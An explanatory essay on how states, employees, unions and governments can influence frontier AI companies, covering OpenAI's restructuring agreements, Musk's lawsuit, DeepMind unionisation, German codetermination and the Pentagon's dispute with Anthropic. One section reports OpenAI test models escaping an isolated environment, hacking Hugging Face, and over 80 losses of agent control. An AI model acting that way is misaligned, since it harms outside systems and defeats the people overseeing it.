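In 2025 the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded changes to OpenAI's plans. OpenAI began as a charity, and American states supervise charities for the public, so it had less freedom to refuse than Anthropic's founders, who could refuse any plan to let the public choose their company's trustees. The conditions the attorneys general secured cover some decisions about how OpenAI develops and releases models.

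### Why a state can supervise OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A charity has no owners to watch its directors, and the people it exists to help are usually too numerous and scattered to do so, so the law gives that task to the state's attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", which means Delaware's attorney general represents everyone's interests when overseeing OpenAI.

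California also has authority, because OpenAI operates and holds assets there. CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025) reports that a deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI in December 2024 about clauses in its founding documents that irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose. Developers founded as ordinary businesses have no such clauses.

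### From the 2023 dismissal to the restructuring

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and investors' profits were capped. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. A majority of employees threatened to quit unless he was reinstated, and he returned within days, with a largely new board. The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff.

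The episode alarmed investors. To reassure them, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Under its December 2024 proposal, a public benefit corporation would have run the business while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in fields such as health and education.

Both attorneys general could have challenged the conversion. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, and a coalition of nonprofits and labour groups petitioned California's, Rob Bonta, to stop it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice says the two officials prompted the change. SoftBank had recently invested $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief said nothing had really changed from its perspective.

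SoftBank had a point, because the nonprofit's new control is much narrower than its old control. According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, the mission used to come before profit in everything the business did, but now does so only on safety and security. The nonprofit also lost its management-level control and its exclusive right to govern any AGI that OpenAI builds. In return, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company, worth about $130 billion at the time.

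### What OpenAI promised

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out OpenAI's agreement with the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a Statement of No Objection the next day, after securing nearly the same commitments.

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It holds these powers through a special class of shares, Class N. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission or creates other shares with votes on directors. As a stockholder, the Foundation could sue to protect these rights. The attorneys general could take action against the Foundation's directors for using the rights badly, for example by keeping company directors who undermined the mission. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board,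 so to remove such directors they would have to dismiss themselves or their colleagues. The memorandum also lets the Foundation decide whether to give up its Class N shares.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. This is much stricter than the usual duty at a public benefit corporation to balance competing interests. The rule is in the company's charter, as California's memorandum records. Read literally, the memorandum commits OpenAI only to having the rule in its charter, so a director who broke the rule might not put OpenAI in breach of the memorandum. An attorney general might instead have to argue that the Foundation had failed in its duty by leaving the director in place.

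The rule removes profit from the decision but doesn't specify what the mission requires. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who believed that could approve a risky release for the sake of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for it.

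The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over models. It oversees safety practices in development and deployment, and it can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters. OpenAI must give California a copy of the contract and any material amendment, and must notify the state before materially changing the committee's authority. If the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle intervene, but the agreements don't give them the power to halt the model themselves.

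Members of another Foundation committee must be available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available to meet them every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. These duties are easy to enforce because a court can tell whether a report exists.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. This gives the state time to go to court before a change takes effect. The attorney general can hire experts to study most such changes at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement does not cover decisions about models, and OpenAI could start a training run of any size without telling either state.

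Disputes under California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order compliance. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. This commitment would reach further than the other promises if anyone could enforce it. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish the Charter as the principles it will follow. However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that the commitment isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind OpenAI legally.

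### The first year

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. Its findings on the main commitments were as follows.

| Commitment | Finding |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove directors | Compliant |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially non-compliant |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant, but the contract is not public |
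| The committee can halt releases | Compliant |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially non-compliant |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Not yet done, due in late October |
| The company publishes an annual report | None yet, first one due soon |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general | Presumed compliant, with nothing public |
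| The Foundation gives notice of major changes | Presumed compliant, with no known change that required it |

The reviewers had to presume that OpenAI complied on several points because only OpenAI and the two states can see the evidence. They regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but they gave OpenAI credit where they found grounds for it. Their best evidence in its favour came from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for delays to models, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. He did not name the models in the testimony they quote, so outsiders cannot judge how much the delays harmed OpenAI or what they achieved.

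OpenAI settled one of the open points on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, to the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. The Foundation credited the attorneys general with helping strengthen its governance. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by other critics, objects that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well.

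A more serious test had come in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had known about earlier escapes, and it found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had staff to help them oversee the company.

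The attack happened during development, so a power to halt releases would have come too late. The committee also oversees development, but whether it can stop a test or a training run depends partly on a board resolution from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. In August the company paused many training and testing jobs for Astra, its next model, until they met stricter security standards, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. A public body that wanted a say in the pace of AI would want to control these decisions, but the published terms do not clearly take them away from management.

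**California's response.** Bonta opened an investigation in September and soon subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance. It asks for court orders, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

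If a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. An order to change how the company tests models would matter far more. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Neither claim relies on the 2025 memorandum or on charity law. California is using laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which it could also use against a developer that had never been a charity. Florida has no agreement with OpenAI but is asking for more than California. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general wants a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees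 it. If granted, the injunction would apply at an earlier stage of development than the power to halt a release.

### What a share listing would change

OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing to 2027. The agreements do not forbid a listing, and the Foundation's Class N rights should survive it unless somebody changes them. Materially reducing those rights would require the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to the state. This safeguard is weak because most of the people giving consent would be the company directors who had planned the listing. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will continue.

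New shareholders could gain some influence over the board. Holders of two-thirds of the votes can already remove directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The coalition estimates that the Foundation's stake may have fallen to about 22 per cent after OpenAI raised money in March 2026. If votes are proportional to shareholdings, removing a director over the Foundation's objection would take about 86 per cent of the other votes. That percentage falls each time OpenAI issues new shares to anyone else. The Foundation would still choose the replacement for any director removed.

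A listing could also affect the Foundation's judgment. It will receive extra shares if the price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives its directors a reason to favour speed when they should be cautious. But a prospectus would probably have to explain the Foundation's rights in more detail than OpenAI has so far, as Anthropic's prospectus did for its trust.

### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

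Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024, by then the owner of a rival developer, he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He also alleged that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense and that Microsoft, a major investor, had helped OpenAI breach the trust. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring.

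Musk first had to show that he was entitled to sue. Donors to a charity usually give up control of their money, and California's attorney general had refused him relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). His case therefore depended on whether his gifts had created a trust. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called that question "a toss-up" and declined to block the restructuring while the case went on, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she let the main claims go to trial.

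After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim from when he knew, or should have known, of the harm. Musk said he only understood in 2023 what OpenAI was becoming, but OpenAI argued that someone so close to its founding should have known much sooner. The jury's finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

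The jurors did not decide whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Two law professors had testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, and one of them said it had created about $200 billion of value for the nonprofit. The verdict does not settle whether they were right, or whether a donor who sued in time could have won.

The case shows how few people can even try to enforce a nonprofit's rules. Pearls and Irritations' *Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI* concludes that it is hard to rely on private individuals to do this. Musk had given millions and could pay for years of litigation, but he lost because he sued too late. He also had a commercial reason to damage OpenAI, as its lawyers told the jury. A translator who thinks OpenAI has abandoned its mission to benefit humanity is one of the charity's beneficiaries but has given it nothing. Such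 a person would normally have to ask an attorney general to act, which makes the two states' willingness to enforce the agreements more important.

### How far the public's power reaches

The agreements meet the test for binding input on one important point. Unlike Facebook, which repealed its users' right to vote, OpenAI cannot repeal the agreements by itself, and outside officials can take it to court. Fried and Reiter's complaint that mission guardians answer to nobody applies less to the Foundation than to Anthropic's trust, because an attorney general can sue the Foundation's directors.

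The public has only an indirect say in these agreements. Californians and Delawareans can vote out their attorney general, but they are also voting on how the office handles crime, housing and consumer fraud. Nobody else has a vote, although OpenAI's charity is meant to benefit everyone. OpenAI and the two offices negotiated the terms in private, and no electorate or citizens' panel approved them. Ebrahim argues in *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (Tufts Now, 2026) that the public deserves to see why the attorneys general approved the restructuring. Members of the public cannot make an attorney general enforce the terms, and a future California attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end that state's memorandum.

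States also have economic interests in AI companies. The first commitment in California's memorandum is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the document praises the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. According to the Los Angeles Times, investment in AI companies, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, has helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. This might make a state official hesitate to slow either company down. Bonta still sued OpenAI, which suggests that the state's dependence has limits, but he did so only after an attack that made headlines worldwide.

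The agreements also leave OpenAI's purpose to its managers. If OpenAI planned a model to automate AI research, the safety committee could object that the model might escape its controls. It would be much harder for the committee to object that the model would put programmers out of work, unless "safety and security" means far more in the unpublished contract than it usually does. The attorneys general could have asked for more in 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to object. For instance, they could have required the Foundation to let a panel of citizens choose some of its directors.

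No state has the same power over Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic, because none of them began as a charity. Founders of a new AI company can also avoid it by starting as a business.

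## Employees' power over what their companies build

Every developer depends on its engineers and researchers, who know about a project long before the public does and can refuse to work on it or leave. OpenAI's staff used that power in 2023 to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed. But employees in the United States and Britain have no legal right to a say in what their company builds.

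### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned in May. Google said it would not renew the contract. Days later it published principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

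Because the promise covered design, it restricted what Google could build as well as whom it could sell to. But nobody outside Google could enforce it. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not say how the company would be held accountable for following the principles. Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), six years and eight months after making it.

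In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, but Google did not back down. Current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, from HR NEWS, reports that Google had also fired American employees who protested in 2024 against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. One researcher said staff had only ever had indirect leverage, by making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth.

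Even the Google employees' victory in 2018 changed only what their own company did. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress.

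A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate from slightly later that day that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed. The estimate used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

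The statement reveals little about employees' power over management, because managers signed it too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did not ask any company to slow down. The companies therefore made no concession they could later withdraw. Several of their leaders went on to call for a slowdown themselves.

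Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, criticised the statement for playing down the danger. Mowshowitz thought the careful wording was justified by the signatures it attracted. Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should decide the pace of progress. He added that this is impossible unless the public and policymakers have the information they need.

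### Unions

Staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London, are trying to gain more lasting power through a union. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. Staff outside the union had no vote. The campaigners also want Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds.

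Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. At the start of December, a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was due soon, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The union needs only a simple majority of those who vote, under rules explained in *Employment Rights Act 2025* (Nwaneke, 2026). British law previously also required yes votes from 40 per cent of the workers concerned, which would have been about 480 people in this case.

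Even if the union wins recognition, Google will not have to bargain over what it builds. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance are outside the scope of collective bargaining. Google could still agree to more than the law requires, such as a right to refuse projects. But most British collective agreements are binding "in honour only", according to Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), so a union whose employer breaks one has to rely on industrial action rather than the courts. A right written into each person's employment contract would be easier to enforce. It would protect a researcher who refused to work on a weapon, but Google could still give the work to someone else.

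American law gives employees no more say. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons, though it must bargain over the effects on staff. A court would probably treat a decision to train a new model similarly.

Google has made some smaller concessions. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in November the company agreed to let another union, Prospect, speak to its British staff. New rules on union access to workplaces had taken effect days earlier. Google also changed a contract clause that barred researchers for life from criticising the company. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, had publicised the clause after resigning in October over military work. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se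 battent pour révéler au monde* reports that Google removed the restriction on former employees from new contracts but left it in existing ones. By December it was considering changing those too, according to Steinhorn. These concessions make it easier for employees to organise and speak out, but none restricts what Google may build.

### Codetermination in Germany

German law gives employees seats on the supervisory boards of larger companies, a system known as codetermination. The supervisory board appoints and oversees the management board, which runs the business. Under the Codetermination Act of 1976, employees and unions fill half the seats on the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany. At most companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, they fill a third.

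Employees with half the seats on a board still have less than half the power. If a vote is tied and a second ballot is tied too, the chair gets an extra vote. The shareholders' directors can choose the chair alone if no candidate wins two-thirds of the full board. One of the employees' seats also goes to a senior manager, who may side with the shareholders.

The supervisory board cannot manage the company, so employee directors cannot order a new product. But the company's articles or the board itself must list certain transactions that need the board's consent, and these often include large investments. The shareholders' side can use the chair's extra vote to keep an item off the board's list. If the board refuses consent, the managers can appeal to the shareholders, who can overrule the board with three-quarters of the votes cast.

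Employees also elect works councils at individual workplaces. A council can hold up changes to working hours, or new software that monitors staff, until the company reaches a deal with it or a conciliation board decides. On investment and production plans, employees mainly have a right to be informed and consulted. If a new model led to mass redundancies, the works council could usually secure compensation for the staff, but it could not stop the company from training the model.

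A separate law gives Volkswagen's employees more power. The company needs two-thirds of its supervisory board to agree before it builds or relocates a factory. Employees hold half the seats, so they can block the decision if they vote together.

### Evidence on employee directors

"Labor in the Boardroom" (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, provides the best evidence on what employee directors do. Until August 1994, German law gave employees a third of the board seats even at many small stock corporations. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep the seats. The researchers compared corporations founded before and after the reform. To allow for other differences between older and younger firms, they also looked at limited liability companies founded at the same times, which the reform did not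 affect.

The study found that companies with employee directors had about 40 per cent more fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery, in its main estimates. This contradicted economists' long-standing worry that owners would invest less if employees could claim more of the returns. These companies also outsourced less. Employee directors did not raise wages and had no clear effect on profitability.

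Boards split equally between employees and shareholders may work differently. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in 2004 that German companies with such boards traded at a 31 per cent discount to those where employees had a third of the seats. That comparison is weaker because the companies with equal boards were also larger and may have differed in other ways. In 2022, Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy reviewed the wider evidence and found that codetermination had either no effect or small positive effects on workers and companies. One of their explanations is that codetermination laws give employees little authority.

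These studies mostly measure wages, investment and profits. They do not show whether employee directors make a company choose products that are better for the public, which is what matters most for frontier AI.

### A vote on a training run

Suppose the imagined company from the first section has 6,000 employees and a German-style supervisory board. At that size the board has 12 members, six representing the shareholders and six representing the employees. Four of the employee representatives work at the company, including one senior manager, and unions nominate the other two. Management wants to spend $5 billion on training a model to automate AI research, and any training run above $1 billion needs the board's consent.

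| How the directors vote | Result |
|---|---|
| All six employee directors oppose the run and all six shareholder directors support it | Two tied ballots, then the chair's extra vote approves it, 7 to 6 |
| The senior manager sides with the shareholders | The board approves it on the first ballot, 7 to 5 |
| One shareholder director joins the employees | The board refuses consent, 7 to 5 |
| The board splits 6 to 6, but the company has a two-thirds rule like Volkswagen's | The board refuses consent, because approval needs eight votes |

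Under the ordinary German rules, the employees need an ally among the shareholders' representatives on the board. Even if they have one, the shareholders could overrule the board with three-quarters of the votes. If everyone voted, Elon Musk could do this alone at SpaceX, where he was due to hold 82 per cent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg would need about 36 per cent of the votes he does not control at Meta, and Alphabet's two founders would need about 47 per cent of the votes they do not control there.

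If the vote followed a two-thirds rule and could not be appealed to shareholders, employees would have a binding veto over the run, but they still could not make the company build a medical model instead. The electorate would also be narrow, since contractors who rate the model's answers might not get a vote, and programmers at other companies who expect the model to replace them certainly would not.

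### Proposals for AI companies

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends several ways to give employees and the public more power in AI companies. Committees of workers at OpenAI and Anthropic could have a say in decisions that managers now make. Companies could also issue employees shares with extra votes, as the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks did when it went public in 2021. Those shares carry ten votes each, and *Shared Code* predicts that employees will gain control of the board over time. Anthropic's employees also have special shares, but these carry votes only on limited matters.

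The proposal also includes a rotating council of experts and members of the public. The council might hold a seat on the company's board, and its decisions "may or may not be binding". With one seat, it could get information and try to persuade the other directors, but they could outvote it.

*Shared Code* praises codetermination for encouraging long-term investment, which fits the findings of Jäger and colleagues. At a frontier company, though, much long-term investment goes on chips and data centres. If employee directors encouraged such investment there, they might speed up AI development, even if they were put on the board to slow it down.

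Campaigners took up the subject at an invitation-only conference in the Palace of Westminster on 20 November 2026, hosted by Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords. According to Democratic Intelligence's *AI* (2026), research centres at Oxford and Harvard convened the event for 100 policymakers, laboratory staff, trade unionists and scholars. It was to close with a public pledge, in a session where Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, was due to speak. A pledge can bind only the people and companies that agree to it.

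One of the speakers, the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, has long proposed a more radical reform in which two chambers, one for investors and one for workers, would govern each company. Major decisions would require a majority in both. Unlike the German system, this would give employees a right of veto that no casting vote could override.

### Whether employees can speak for the public

Employees of frontier companies are a small and unusually well-paid group, and many own shares that gain value when the company grows. *Shared Code* concedes that employees cannot necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest when a few of them stand to gain large sums. The OpenAI staff who demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023 had a lucrative share sale pending, though they may well have had other reasons too. Employee directors do not always protect outsiders either. Half of Volkswagen's supervisory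 board represented employees while the company was cheating on diesel emissions tests.

The Maven protesters had no obvious financial reason to object, and Liguori gave up her job. But employees who act on conscience speak only for themselves. DeepMind's campaigners care most about military uses, and one told Steinhorn that American AI workers worry more about human extinction. The public might care more about jobs or electricity bills than about either.

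The case for giving employees power is that they may learn of a dangerous test months before a regulator does, and that a company cannot easily replace its best researchers. Liguori argues that AI regulation cannot work unless employees are free to speak, because they are the first to see the technology develop. This early knowledge is a strong reason to protect whistleblowers and to let employees refer a project to an outside body, but a weaker reason to let them decide on the project themselves, since a public panel could use their evidence without sharing their financial interest.

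Employees may also lose their leverage. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable. A model that automates AI research would help a company make that claim, so staff have more power to oppose the model before the training run than after it.

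## Governments as customers and part-owners of AI companies

A government can refuse to buy an AI company's product, take a stake in the company, or pay for a model of its own. Elected officials or their appointees usually make these choices, so each might seem to give the public a say. In 2026, the US government tried using its buying power in a dispute with Anthropic over what the military could do with Claude.

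### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon's use allowed some uses that Anthropic's commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations. They always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

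In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run a weapon by itself, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, extending the demand to Anthropic's competitors.

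Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*.

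### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the dispute involves two laws with different routes of appeal: an older defence procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement statute | 2018 Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
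| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same acts, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused its contract terms |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers and stop buying Claude. But she found that it had gone much further to make an example of a critic, which violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In its own risk memo, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the Pentagon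 acted.

The evidence of a security threat was weak. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation, because Anthropic has no access to the models once they are on the Pentagon's systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk memo, was also negotiating the contract. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

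The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the 2018 Act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

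The majority found that Anthropic could influence the model because the company had trained it and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety for years and acted only when the company refused its terms.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it ends a list of hostile ones. If the phrase covers more, the government can blacklist any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction it dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the majority's reading could even cover a software firm that can cut off customers who do not pay.

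The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's ruling, since the older law requires an adversary. The two courts still disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Lin's account better explains the scale of the response, because a dispute over contract terms did not require a ban on unrelated business with Anthropic. The majority's account explains why the Pentagon first objected to Anthropic, and both could be partly right, since Lin was also judging the wider boycott.

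Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Unless the court changes its decision, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies may still buy it.

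### How a buyer can shape a model

A company with enough other customers can evidently afford to turn down the Pentagon. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. Anthropic still refused to give way, and in November it listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

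The Pentagon also had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google's Gemini deal followed in April. If one developer refuses a use on principle, the buyer may be able to turn to a competitor.

The appeals ruling also gives the Pentagon influence over earlier decisions, including what a model is for, which abilities to favour and what goes into its constitution. The majority treated training refusals into a model as a reason to exclude its maker, so a developer that wants defence contracts has a reason to leave those refusals out or to build a separate model for the military. The Pentagon did not order Anthropic to build anything, but a large enough customer can make some projects much more attractive than others.

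Michael described a broader disagreement in a television interview on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's order records only two exclusions that Anthropic insisted on keeping. If the Pentagon wanted a model for designing weapons, the dispute had more to do with a model's basic purpose than the court record suggests.

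### Why the Pentagon's demand was not public input

Hegseth presented his demand as democratic, saying that the president and "the American people alone" would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Hegseth's argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

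But nobody had asked the American people whether they wanted AI to watch them or to choose military targets. Hegseth imposed the "any lawful use" clause by memo, and his officials negotiated with Anthropic largely in private. The older procurement law gave Congress a small part by requiring the defence secretary to tell its committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures.

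The word "lawful" also protects the public less than it might seem to, because it leaves the limits to existing legislation, which Amodei complained had not caught up with the technology. If Congress had debated AI surveillance and expressly allowed it, the Pentagon could have claimed public authority for its demand. Without such a debate, a few officials and a few executives were arguing over which side should decide.

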